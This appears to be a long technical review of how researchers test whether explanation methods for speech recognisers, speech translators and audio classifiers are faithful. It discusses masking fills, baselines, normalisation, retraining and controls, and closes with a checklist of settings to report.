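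Wu and colleagues built an explanation from each ranking by adding frames, highest-ranked first, until the transcript counted as unchanged. They ran this on 100 recordings with three recognisers (Google's, Sphinx and DeepSpeech) and judged the explanations by size, where smaller was better, and by consistency, meaning whether explanations for different recognisers contained mostly the same frames.

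The two criteria conflict. With the WER rule, Causal's explanations contained 92% of the frames on average and were 98% consistent, but two random sets of that size would share 92% of their frames. Fault localisation with the similarity rule did better. Its explanations contained 56% of the frames and were 74% consistent, compared with about 56% expected by chance. Neither criterion tests faithfulness, and explanations may differ because the models do, as with the nine copies of the command classifier.

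### SPES: a map for every token

Sphinx and DeepSpeech don't write each token on the basis of the previous ones, as Whisper does. Fucci and colleagues designed SPES for models that do. It explains one token at a time, with the earlier tokens fixed. SPES forms its spectrogram patches at three levels of detail (400, 500 and 600 patches per second, up to a limit for long recordings) and runs the model 20,000 times with a random half of them masked. Each time, it compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens with the original ones, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

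KL = Σ (over every token v) p(v) × ln [p(v) / p̃(v)]

Here p is the original probability and p̃ is the probability under the mask. A patch's score is the average KL divergence over the runs that masked it. In another 2,000 runs, SPES masks earlier tokens in the same way, so every token gets one map of scores for the audio and one for the preceding text. Since KL divergence is never negative, a patch that made the token less likely can score as highly as one that made it more likely.

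To test the maps, Fucci and colleagues combined the maps for each sentence into one and removed the top-ranked parts of the spectrogram in steps of 5%. They measured WER for recognition and BLEU, which scores overlap with a reference translation, for translation. The table shows the areas under the curves, which are roughly averages over all levels of removal. A good explanation should give a high WER and a low BLEU.

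| Method | English recognition (WER) | English to German (BLEU) | English to Spanish (BLEU) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SPES | 92.54 | 2.34 | 2.45 |
| SPES, token probability instead of KL | 87.44 | 4.76 | 4.99 |
| Masking single points | 71.39 | 8.79 | 9.03 |
| Bubble Noise | 65.02 | 10.85 | 13.01 |

Bubble Noise covers the spectrogram with noise except in random oval gaps. It had only 1,000 runs per explanation because it is slow, but SPES also beat it when both had 1,000 runs.

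Fucci and colleagues capped WER at 100, since a recogniser that outputs long passages not in the audio can score far above that. An average of 92.54 is close to the cap, so the transcripts were almost entirely wrong over most of the curve. Comparing SPES with another good method would therefore need steps smaller than 5%. Neither rival method is a random ranking, so the table also doesn't show how far each method is above chance.

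### LEAF-X: explanations from attention

Using the model's own attention weights as explanations takes less compute than running the model thousands of times per recording, but on their own they are incomplete. In *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models*, Papi, Fucci and colleagues (2025) compared the decoder's attention to the audio with feature-attribution maps and found that it captured only about half of the input's relevance.

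LEAF-X, the method introduced in *Listening with Attention*, tries to improve on raw attention. It gives more influence to attention heads (the model's separate sets of weights) that concentrate on a few frames. For a head with weights a_t over T frames:

influence = (1 − H / log T)^(1/τ), where H = −Σ a_t log a_t

and τ is a setting. A head that spreads its attention evenly has no influence, and one that attends to a single frame has an influence of 1. LEAF-X then combines the layers, using gradients to play down attention that hardly affects the token. It can also switch off each layer's attention to the audio and give more weight to the layers whose loss hurts the prediction most.

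*Listening with Attention* tests the result with two curves. For the deletion curve, it removes the top-ranked frames and tracks the rise in WER. For the insertion curve, it starts from a fully masked recording, adds the same frames back and tracks how many tokens become correct.

On D-AOPC, a separate deletion score, LEAF-X got 0.45 for Whisper large-v3, compared with 0.51 for the next-best method and 0.72 for LIME. Lower is better, the reverse of the usual AOPC. The estimated variation between runs is 0.03 to 0.07, so LEAF-X's lead is convincing over LIME but not over the next-best method. The paper also rescales all its scores to between 0 and 1, so they don't show how much confidence the model lost.

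The paper presents the two curves as support for faithfulness, "not as proof of full causal sufficiency". One reason for caution is that a recogniser can infer a word from the words around it, so accuracy may recover before the insertion test restores that word's audio.

### Explaining one word against another

Sometimes an explanation has to show why a model chose one word over a specific alternative. When "I am curious" is translated into Italian, "curious" becomes "curiosa" if the speaker is a woman and "curioso" if the speaker is a man, and a translation system may choose the form from the speaker's voice. An ordinary explanation of "curiosa" mostly highlights the sound of "curious", which the model needs to produce either form.

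Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025), in *The Unheard Alternative*, adapted SPES to this question. Text researchers usually take the fall in the chosen word's probability and subtract the fall in the alternative's. Conti and colleagues instead score the change in the chosen word's share of the two:

p(chosen) / [p(chosen) + p(alternative)] − p̃(chosen) / [p̃(chosen) + p̃(alternative)]

Suppose "curiosa" has a probability of 0.90 and "curioso" 0.001, and masking the word "curious" changes them to 0.30 and 0.002. The usual score, the fall in the difference between the two probabilities, is 0.601. This is almost the same as the fall of 0.60 in the probability of "curiosa" alone, but the share of "curiosa" in the two words' total probability falls by only 0.006. If masking another patch changes both probabilities to 0.40, that share falls by 0.50.

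A translation of masked audio may contain neither the feminine nor the masculine form, so Conti and colleagues report two numbers. Coverage is the percentage of cases in which the output still contains one of the forms, and the flip rate is the percentage of those cases in which the form has switched. In English-to-French translation, removing the top 2% of features ranked by the usual difference lowered coverage below 20%, while removing the top 20% ranked by the new score left it above 30%. Among the covered cases, removing the top 5% by the new score switched over 70% of feminine forms to masculine but only about 30% of masculine forms to feminine, perhaps because the model uses masculine as a default that needs no evidence from the voice.

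The flip rate should be reported with coverage because it is calculated only on the covered cases. If coverage were 40%, a flip rate of 70% would mean a switch in only 28% of all cases. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025), a later study using the same method, flipped the gender in 37% to 47% of examples by hiding 1% to 20% of the features. It mainly analysed those examples, so its findings may not hold for the majority that didn't flip.

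### Words the model can guess

In the first table, "the" keeps a probability of 0.60 without its sound because few other words fit between "Turn" and "bedroom". As with wav2vec 2.0's mask vector, this high probability doesn't show that the model ignored the sound when it was there. Sailor and colleagues warn that a small fall in probability doesn't mean a word came from context alone.

*Looking Enhances Listening* compared how well a speech recogniser and a language model guessed nouns replaced with silence in spoken picture captions. The recogniser, trained on masked speech, recovered 46.0% of the nouns. The language model, which received only the text, got 34% right, or 45% counting only the cases where its guess was one of the masked nouns. The predictability of the text could therefore explain nearly all of the recogniser's success.

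How well a speech recogniser guesses masked words depends on the type of word and on how the recogniser was trained. In *Multimodal Speech Recognition with Unstructured Audio Masking*, a recogniser without images recovered 56.7% of masked numbers but 26.0% of masked verbs. A version that had images but no masking in training recovered 4.3% of masked nouns.

The surrounding sound can help as well as the surrounding words. Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*, silenced numbers in public test recordings, with a margin of 120 milliseconds on each side. Of 62 numbers from European Parliament speeches that were hard to guess from the text, the recogniser Cohere-Transcribe still wrote 36% correctly. To separate the two kinds of context, Lebryk and colleagues computed:

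audio lift = [log p(number | masked recording) − log p(number | silent recording)] / characters in the number

Both terms use the same fixed text. For Cohere-Transcribe, the lift averaged 1.52 on real recordings and 0.54 when a generic synthetic voice read the same sentences. The difference must come from the voice or the recording, which suggests that the model had learned to recognise the benchmark. Whisper large-v3's lift was higher with the synthetic voice. A tester can reduce the risk of benchmark recognition by using recordings newer than the model.

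The silent recording is also a useful baseline for sufficiency because, with fixed tokens, the decoder still receives the text of earlier words after the test has removed their sound. If "down" has a probability of 0.95 with the original recording and 0.60 with silence and the text "Turn the bedroom heat", the sufficiency drop for that word can be at most 0.35, unless the remaining sound misleads the model. Some recognisers tend to end the transcript when they receive only silence. Moonshine gave ending the transcript a probability of 0.76, so Lebryk and colleagues excluded that option from both terms and rescaled the remaining probabilities.

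To check whether a recogniser uses the sound of a word it could have guessed, a tester can replace that word in the audio with a different one. If the same speaker's "kitchen" replaces "bedroom" and the transcript changes to "kitchen", the recogniser used the sound. Lebryk and colleagues found similar conflicts already present where the benchmark's official transcript was wrong. Whisper reproduced 2% of these errors even though the audio contradicted them, and Cohere-Transcribe reproduced 30%.

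### Errors that spread to later words

Masking one word can also make the recogniser get other words wrong, even when their audio is intact. When it produced "In the bedroom he sat down", it lost "heat" because it had started a different sentence. *Exploratory Evaluation of Speech Content Masking* (2024) warns that any type of mask can change the usual structure of a sentence and so mislead a recogniser that uses a language model.

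In *Looking Enhances Listening*, replacing common nouns, 17.5% of all words, with white noise raised WER from 16.4% to 43.5%. The recogniser recovered 43.3% of the nouns, so the lost ones explain at most 10 of the 27 points. The other 17 must come from wrong or extra words elsewhere. A missing noun can disrupt recognition of the rest of the sentence, but some of these errors have simpler causes. The masks extended beyond each noun by a quarter of its length on both sides, and the recogniser had trained on masked speech, which may have made it less accurate in general.

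Fixed tokens largely prevent errors from spreading, because the decoder continues from the original text even when it would have written something else. In Sailor and colleagues' tests, only 1.33% of words two or more places from the mask lost more than half their probability. Fixed tokens are therefore better for deciding which sound supports which word, while free transcription is better for measuring how much masking damages the transcript. If masking a word lowers its own log-probability only slightly but raises WER a lot, an early error has probably spread.

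### Sound and lip movements

Some speech recognisers use video of the speaker's lips as well as sound. Cappellazzo, Petridis and Pantic (2026), in *Dr. SHAP-AV*, estimated how much six such recognisers rely on audio and on video. They computed Shapley values for the log-probability of every output token, holding earlier tokens fixed, and masked audio and video features inside the model by replacing them with zeros. The audio share is the sum of the absolute values for audio features divided by the sum for all features.

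On clean speech, the audio share was 63% to 73% for most models. With background chatter ten times as powerful as the speech, it fell to about 38% to 46%. The share for one model, Auto-AVSR, stayed near 57% at every noise level. Cappellazzo and colleagues interpret the high shares in noise as a persistent bias towards audio.

Absolute values make it hard to judge how much of the audio share in noise supports the output. If 50 audio features contribute +0.01 each and another 50 contribute −0.01 each, they have no net effect, yet they add 1.0 to the audio total. Features that mislead the model also count as reliance on sound. Reporting positive and negative contributions separately would show the supporting share.

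### Replies to questions about a recording

Models can often answer questions about a recording without the audio. In *All That Glitters Is Not Audio*, eight models averaged 68.6% on the MMAU benchmark with audio and 44.6% without it, while guessing would score 25%. Some of the benchmark's questions can be answered from their wording alone, such as one about the source of a "moo sound".

Mousavi, Jain and colleagues (*Investigating Faithfulness in Large Audio Language Models*, 2025) masked parts of the recordings given to Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni, which wrote out their reasoning before answering. A language model rated how closely the reasoning after masking matched the original, from 1 (contradictory) to 5 (the same meaning). Both models' answers and reasoning stayed fairly stable until the masks covered more than 60% of the sound. Many of the questions were about a speaker's gender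 or emotion, or which animal was making a noise, so the remaining 40% may well have contained enough evidence to answer them.

With the sound completely silenced, Audio Flamingo 3 still scored 3.65 on MMAU, while Qwen2.5-Omni often replied that it could hear nothing. Mousavi and colleagues treat the high score as a sign of invented reasoning. But *All That Glitters Is Not Audio* found that Audio Flamingo 3 keeps 81% of its MMAU accuracy without audio. Much of its reasoning may therefore come from the question, whether or not it receives the recording. Comparing its reasoning on the same question for two unrelated recordings would show what score to expect by chance.

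Another test masked either the speech or the background sounds in recordings where the answer depended on both. Answers got worse either way, but more so when the background was masked. By the logic of an ordinary deletion test, the background therefore mattered more. But Mousavi and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on speech, and suggest that the models invent details more easily from spoken context than from background sounds. Adding a spoken wrong answer to recordings of animals also cut Audio Flamingo 3's accuracy from about 75% to 25%.

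The fixed-token measure can also mislead when a model writes out its reasoning before answering. When Mousavi and colleagues cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes, the final answers often changed, so the answers depended on the reasoning. If a tester masks the audio but keeps the original reasoning, the answer may stay highly probable because the reasoning already implies it. The tester should score the reasoning tokens as well, or ask the model to answer without reasoning first.

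## Testing what a faithfulness score shows about the model

A comprehensiveness score well above the random baseline shows that an explanation predicts how the model responds to the masks used in the test. People usually want to conclude more, such as that one explanation method is better than another or that the model relied on a particular word. These conclusions need further checks, most of which take little compute on short recordings.

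### When the explainer and the test use the same fill

Pastor and colleagues ranked words by zeroing their audio, then tested the ranking by zeroing words again. In "Turn up the bedroom heat", zeroing "up" lowered the model's output for the label "increase" by 0.545, which ranked "up" first. The first step of the comprehensiveness test uses the same measurement, so it can't reveal a mistake in that ranking. If the model was responding to the silent gap rather than the missing word, the ranking and the test would both contain that error.

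Pastor and colleagues acknowledge the overlap but say that comparisons between their methods still hold. That seems right for leave-one-out and LIME, since both filled masked audio with zeros. It would be less fair to compare either with a ranking from attention weights, which involves no masking and so shares no fill with the test. *Mask-Induced Displacement in Audio XAI via Logit Trajectory Decomposition* avoids faithfulness scores because they are higher for explanations made with the same fill as the test.

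A tester can measure this advantage by making one ranking with each of two fills and testing both rankings with both fills. In this invented example, the numbers are comprehensiveness scores:

| Ranking made with | Tested with zeros | Tested with room tone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zeros | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Room tone | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Random order | 0.30 | 0.25 |

Each ranking scores best with its own fill, by 0.15. Both also beat the random order when tested with the other fill, so they capture something about the recording that doesn't depend on the fill. If the zeros ranking had fallen to 0.25 with room tone, it would mainly have reflected the model's response to silence.

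Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, ran this check on an image classifier. They computed Shapley values for 25 patches per photograph with four fills: the dataset's average colour, patches from other photographs, a colour sampled from the same photograph, and a reconstruction from the surrounding pixels. They tested each set of values with all four fills, using two measures. The matching fill scored best in six of the eight comparisons and trailed by less than 0.002 in the other two.

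The largest penalty for using different fills in the explanation and the test was 0.072. When the test used reconstruction, Shapley values scored 0.47 if they had used reconstruction too and 0.40 with the worst alternative, still above the 0.35 scored by the best method of another kind. A matching fill could therefore explain a small lead in this experiment, but not a large one. The penalty may be quite different for speech, where a fill can sound like a consonant or cause a recogniser to output words that nobody said.

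### Removing words from both ends of the ranking

The choice of fill can also change which explanation method ranks highest. Blücher and colleagues ranked several methods on 100 photographs in 40 set-ups that varied the fill, the number of patches and the classifier. They got 17 different rankings when they removed the most influential patches first, and 23 when they removed the least influential first. Someone could therefore probably find a set-up that favours almost any method.

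Blücher and colleagues reduced the 40 set-ups to seven different rankings by combining the two tests. In terms of falls in probability, their symmetric relevance gain is:

average fall, highest-ranked first − average fall, lowest-ranked first

In the worked calculation for "increase", the average falls were 0.735 and 0.320, so the gain is the difference, 0.415. A random order scores zero on average, because it makes no difference which end of a random list comes first. The calculation needs no new model runs if the tester has already measured sufficiency.

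To choose a fill, Blücher and colleagues mask random patches and check how much probability the classifier still gives its original label. A higher probability suggests that the fill disturbs the classifier less. Patches from other photographs did badly on this test because they don't match the rest of the image, even though each patch looks natural. Replacing "bedroom" with a word from another recording would probably cause the same problem.

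This check needs care with speech. Lowering a word's volume by 40 dB would do very well on it, because the model might still recognise the word. A fill should both remove the word and leave the original label probable when unimportant words are missing.

### Comparing explanations of different models

*Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) shows that the best and worst scores any ranking of the inputs can reach depend on how the model combines those inputs. So if explanations of one classifier score 0.60 and explanations of another score 0.75, it doesn't follow that the second classifier is easier to explain.

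Their simplest example uses two models that add up fixed contributions from four inputs. Treat the inputs as the words of "Turn the heat down". In model A, the words contribute 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 to the output, from most to least important. In model B, they contribute 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. Comprehensiveness averages the falls over four steps. Edin and colleagues then rescale it:

normalised score = (score − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

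| Ranking | Model A, raw | Model A, normalised | Model B, raw | Model B, normalised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Top two words swapped | 0.725 | 0.90 | 0.775 | 0.77 |
| Reversed | 0.50 | 0 | 0.35 | 0 |

A perfect explanation of model A gets a lower raw score than a flawed explanation of model B. Model A spreads its reliance over more words, so removing any one of them changes the model's output less. The symmetric relevance gain doesn't correct for this difference, because the correct ranking has a gain of 0.25 for model A and 0.55 for model B.

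Edin and colleagues found equally large differences between real text classifiers. On short restaurant and shop reviews, the highest possible score averaged about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a raw score of 0.25 would be close to the best for the first model but poor for the second. Normalising the scores often changed how the models ranked, but usually not how explanation methods ranked within a model. On longer reviews from the same site, for example, the sufficiency rankings before and after normalisation had a rank correlation of 0.47 for models and 0.97 for methods.

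The effect was larger on short texts, so it probably matters for spoken commands. Finding the highest and lowest scores also takes little compute for short recordings, because the 32 masked versions of a five-word command cover every possible order. For longer recordings, Edin and colleagues use a beam search, which extends only the most promising orders at each step. If the search keeps five orders at each step, it takes about 2,000 runs for 20 words.

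Normalised scores become unstable when the range is narrow. If the possible scores for a gender classifier run from 0.01 to 0.03, a difference of 0.01 between two explanations becomes 0.50 after normalisation. Publishing the range with the normalised score would make such cases obvious.

### Scores that rise without better explanations

Even a normalised score depends on how the model behaves when part of its input is missing, which may have little to do with how it behaves in use. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) exploited this difference in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*. They trained a second model to recognise whether a text was complete, had lost its top-ranked words, or consisted only of those words. Their program sent complete texts to the original classifier. It set the probability of the predicted label to 0 for texts without their top-ranked words, and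 to 1 for the top-ranked words alone.

On movie reviews, the trick raised comprehensiveness for attention-based explanations from 0.18 to 0.89, while the classifier's F1 score stayed at 92.4 and the explanations of complete reviews hardly changed. It also raised the score for random explanations from 0.01 to 0.65, well above the 0.38 that LIME scored without it.

The same trick would probably be easier with speech. A run of digital zeros in the middle of a sentence is simple to detect, and the proportion of zeros would often show whether the test had removed the top-ranked words or kept only those. A classifier that wasn't built to exploit the test would also get high comprehensiveness scores if its confidence dropped whenever the audio contained a silent gap, although random rankings would score highly on it too.

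Hsia and colleagues conclude that comprehensiveness and sufficiency are unsuitable as benchmarks to optimise. Their experiment shows that a high score alone can't establish that a model relies on the parts of the input an explanation highlights. It doesn't show that scores are meaningless when nobody has tuned the model to raise them.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, object to masked inputs for a different reason. They argue that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data, but when training included nothing like the masked input, the model's response depends partly on the random starting weights and the training settings. Hase et al. still accept that the missing words caused the fall in probability, since only the input changed.

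Suppose two copies of a command classifier differ only in their random seed and give the same answers on normal recordings. When every word is zeroed, one copy gives "increase" a probability of 0.10 and the other gives it 0.40. That difference alone changes a five-step comprehensiveness score by 0.06, even though it has nothing to do with any particular word. Repeating the test on copies trained with other seeds, as Shen and colleagues did for agreement between explanations, would show how large this effect is.

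### Retraining, mask-trained models and planted cues

One remedy is to retrain the model on masked data. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced remove-and-retrain (ROAR). The tester removes the top-ranked parts from every training and test example, trains a new model and measures how much its accuracy falls. The fall can't come from the masks being unfamiliar, because the new model was trained on masked examples. But, as the paper acknowledges, the explanations came from the original model, not the new one. A fall in accuracy therefore shows that the removed parts contained useful information, but not that the original model used it.

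A retrained model can also learn the answer from the masks themselves. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) cites earlier work in which the shape of the masked area leaked information. In speech, the length of a gap could leak information too. If the explainer always picks the word that names the room, a retrained model might learn that a long gap means "bedroom" and a short one means "hall". Splicing the words out, or making every gap the same length, would prevent this.

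*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* lists uses of the method on images, text, graphs and time series, but none on speech. The closest speech experiment in the earlier sections is by Elabid and Arar, who retrained deepfake detectors on recordings without silence. But they removed the same kind of segment from every recording, so they tested how important silence is, not how good an explanation is.

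Hase and colleagues prefer to train the model itself on masked texts. For each text in a training batch, they add a copy with the same label that keeps a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens. Across six datasets, this lowered accuracy on complete texts by only 0.7 percentage points on average and raised accuracy on masked texts by up to 22.9 points. It also changed the faithfulness scores a great deal. On a dataset of yes-or-no questions, the best comprehensiveness score found by random search fell from 0.56 to 0.32.

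Edin and colleagues include this study among eleven that compared raw scores across models. Its raw comparison is still informative, because the best score found by a search approximates the top of the range. The result suggests that training with masks narrows the range rather than making explanations worse. Hase and colleagues similarly warn against choosing an ordinary model because it seems "more easily explained".

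Training a command classifier with masks would give "absent" a fairly clear meaning. The classifier would receive "Turn the … heat down" many times, sometimes labelled "bedroom" and sometimes another room, and should learn how often each room occurs with the remaining words. The fall after masking "bedroom" would then measure what the word adds to the rest of the command.

Several speech and audio models were already trained with masked input, including Fucci and colleagues' translation models and one of the AudioSet classifiers. This helped that classifier mostly with the fill used in training, so the test has to use the same fill. The tester also has to explain the model that people will actually use, because explaining a second copy trained to tolerate masks brings back the main problem with remove-and-retrain.

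A related proposal, EVAL-X, leaves the original model unchanged and trains a separate evaluator on randomly masked inputs. The evaluator then predicts the label from the explanation's words. Hsia and colleagues showed that this test can be passed by picking ten words from each review using only the predicted label and word counts from the training data. The evaluator was 83.7% accurate on these words, close enough to the classifier's 92.5% to pass, although the explanations contained no information about how the classifier reached its answer.

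The third remedy is to test the explainer on cases where the right answer is known. *Large scale evaluation of importance maps in automatic speech recognition* (2020) points out that speech has no equivalent of eye tracking, so researchers can't record which sounds people attend to. TIMIT's hand-marked phonemes and the singing that Mishra and colleagues inserted into instrumental music are partial substitutes, since they show where a sound is but not whether the model used it.

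A tester could plant a cue by adding a faint tone under one word in the training recordings for one label, leaving the recordings for other labels unchanged. If the classifier then gives that label only when the tone is present, the tester knows, without using any explanation method, that it relies on the tone. A good explainer should rank the word with the tone first, wherever the tone occurs. Success would still be limited evidence that the explainer works on real speech, because a tone is a much simpler cue than a word.

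### Separating wording from voice

When masking "really" lowers the probability of "happy", the cause may be the loss of the word, the laugh in the speaker's voice, or both. Pastor and colleagues also tested how the sound of a recording affects the prediction by changing the audio while keeping all the words. They shifted the pitch up and down by as much as five semitones, changed the length by up to 45%, added white noise at 11 levels and simulated the echo of five rooms. The score for each type of change is the average drop in the predicted label's probability across all versions of that change.

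| Recordings | Label | Faster | Slower | Lower pitch | Higher pitch | Echo | Noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fluent Speech Commands, average | Action | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Fluent Speech Commands, average | Object | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| Fluent Speech Commands, average | Location | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| "It's really romantic" | Happy | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.82 | 0.26 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
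| "What am I gonna do, huh?" | Sad | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.98 | 0.09 |

Pitch and speed have little effect on commands, as we'd expect for a task that depends on words. Noise and echo have a larger effect, but they also make the words harder to recognise. The loudest noise was almost as powerful as the speech, so these columns don't isolate the effect of the background.

In the two emotional recordings, the highest LIME score for any word was 0.24 for "happy" and 0.20 for "sad", far below several of the scores in the table. A pitch shift changes the whole recording, while a word score covers one segment, so this gap is not enough to show that the classifier relied on the voice more than the words. Changing the pitch of one word at a time would be a fairer comparison.

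Some of these scores look too large to reflect the effect of pitch or speed. Lowering the pitch of "It's really romantic" by half a semitone, a change of about 3% in frequency, cut the probability of "happy" from 0.95 to 0.329. The probability of "sad" for "What am I gonna do, huh?" started at about 0.98, so for the average fall to be 0.97, even the smallest speed-up, 5%, must have lowered it by about 0.8. A person would probably hear the same emotion after either change. The classifier may have been reacting to side effects of the audio software. One test would be to lower the pitch by half a semitone, raise it again by the same amount and see whether the probability recovers.

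Side effects don't explain everything, though. Across 50 recordings with each label, the "happy" predictions were sensitive to pitch, while the "sad" predictions were sensitive to speed and hardly responded to the same pitch changes.

Speech synthesis allows cleaner comparisons because it can change one property and keep the others fixed. *What Makes Synthetic Speech Sound Sarcastic?* (2026) varied speaking rate, pitch range and loudness while keeping the wording identical, and found that a model's sarcasm scores depended mainly on rate, with slower speech scoring higher. *Probing Speech Emotion Recognition Transformers for Linguistic Knowledge* (2022) varied the wording instead, synthesising positive, neutral and negative sentences. It tested two emotion models built on the same pre-trained wav2vec 2.0 network. The model with all its Transformer layers fine-tuned responded partly to the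 words, while the one that kept the pre-trained layers fixed hardly did.

Another test uses recordings in which the wording doesn't match the emotion in the voice. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, included sentences such as "It's eleven o'clock" spoken with different emotions. From the audio, the five models they tested identified the emotion 16.5% to 34.9% of the time, while always choosing the most common emotion would score 16.9%. Giving Qwen2.5-Omni the transcript as well lowered its accuracy from 34.0% to 19.8%, although the transcript only repeated the words in the audio. This is fairly strong evidence that neutral wording biased its answers towards "neutral".

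The results on sarcastic speech are harder to interpret. No model given only audio beat the 39.0% scored by always choosing the most common emotion. This shows that the models made poor use of the voice, but to show that they followed the words, we'd need to know how many of their wrong answers matched the emotion in the wording.

These are 2025 models, but *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (2026) describes similar results from a later benchmark. When a synthetic voice had one attribute and the words suggested another, the models tended to report the one the words suggested. For models like these, a high score for an emotional word probably reflects the word itself rather than how it was spoken. There is no reason to assume the same of Pastor and colleagues' emotion classifier.

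To separate the two for a single word, a tester can change the wording and the delivery independently. In this invented example, a speech synthesiser that imitates the speaker produces four versions of "It's really romantic", and the table gives the probability of "happy":

| Word | Said with a laugh | Said flatly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| really | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| nearly | 0.90 | 0.45 |

Changing the delivery lowers the probability by 0.45 with either word, while changing the word lowers it by 0.05 with either delivery. If masking "really" had lowered the probability by 0.50, the mask score would mostly reflect the laugh. The synthesised version of the original sentence should get about the same probability as the real recording; otherwise, the classifier is responding to the synthesis.

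The tester should also check that listeners hear the intended difference. *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models* (2026) uses experiments with listeners to argue that conflict between words and voice is a matter of degree, so a slightly flat "really" may not create enough conflict to show whether a classifier uses delivery.

### Words that carry the same cue

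A low score is as easy to misread as a high one. Edin and colleagues describe a model that adds 0.7 to its output if either of two inputs is present, and 0.3 if either of two others is. As with the two halves of the volume command, leave-one-out gives all four inputs a score of zero, so the comprehensiveness score depends on the order in which the software removes the tied inputs. The highest score, 0.60, comes from removing the two inputs worth 0.7 first, and the lowest possible score is 0.325.

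Masking pairs of words reveals this kind of redundancy. For words a and b:

interaction = fall without both − fall without a − fall without b

The interaction between two words is the drop in the model's output when both are removed, minus the drops when each is removed alone. If removing either word alone changes nothing but removing both lowers the output by 0.7, the interaction is 0.7 − 0 − 0 = 0.7. A positive number means that each word can partly stand in for the other. If the model needed both words, removing either one or both would lower the output by 0.7, so the interaction would be 0.7 − 0.7 − 0.7 = −0.7. Five words have ten pairs and ten words have 45, so testing every pair is practical for most commands.

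Shapley values would give each of the two redundant inputs 0.35, the same as if each added 0.35 on its own. Edin and colleagues point out that in such a case the two scores can't both add up to the joint effect of 0.70 and match the individual effects, which are zero. A ranking of single words therefore can't describe the model completely, however faithful the method, and the tester also has to report the joint effect of the pair.

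*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* notes that, even with retraining, accuracy may not fall until the test has removed every copy of a redundant cue. A speaker's pitch, for example, is present in every word, so masking pairs of words doesn't remove it. The tester has to change the pitch of the whole recording instead.

### Controls to run and settings to report

For a five-word command, the 32 masked versions made with one fill supply most of the numbers below. A second fill doubles the work.

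- Make the ranking with two fills and test each version with both. When comparing different explanation methods, include a fill that none of them used.
- Shuffle the explanation's scores among the words and test the result on the same model. Also try ranking the words by loudness and by duration. *Large scale evaluation of importance maps in automatic speech recognition* compares its scores with the amount of speech energy kept, since loud segments may simply contain more of the signal.
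- Remove words from both ends of the ranking and report the difference.
- Give the highest and lowest scores that any ranking could reach, and normalise before comparing models.
- Mask pairs of words, especially when several single words score near zero.
- Shift the word boundaries by 25 milliseconds in each direction and see whether the top word changes.
- Before saying that the model used a word, change its wording and its delivery separately. Pass the unchanged recording through the same audio software as a control.
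- If the training code is available, repeat the test on a copy of the model trained with another random seed.

Anyone repeating the test also needs to know:

- the source of the transcript, the aligner and its typical error
- the units, including the treatment of pauses
- the fill, its level and the length of any fades
- whether masking came before or after normalisation
- the removal steps, and the handling of negative scores and ties
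- the output measure, such as probability or log-odds
- any masking in the model's training
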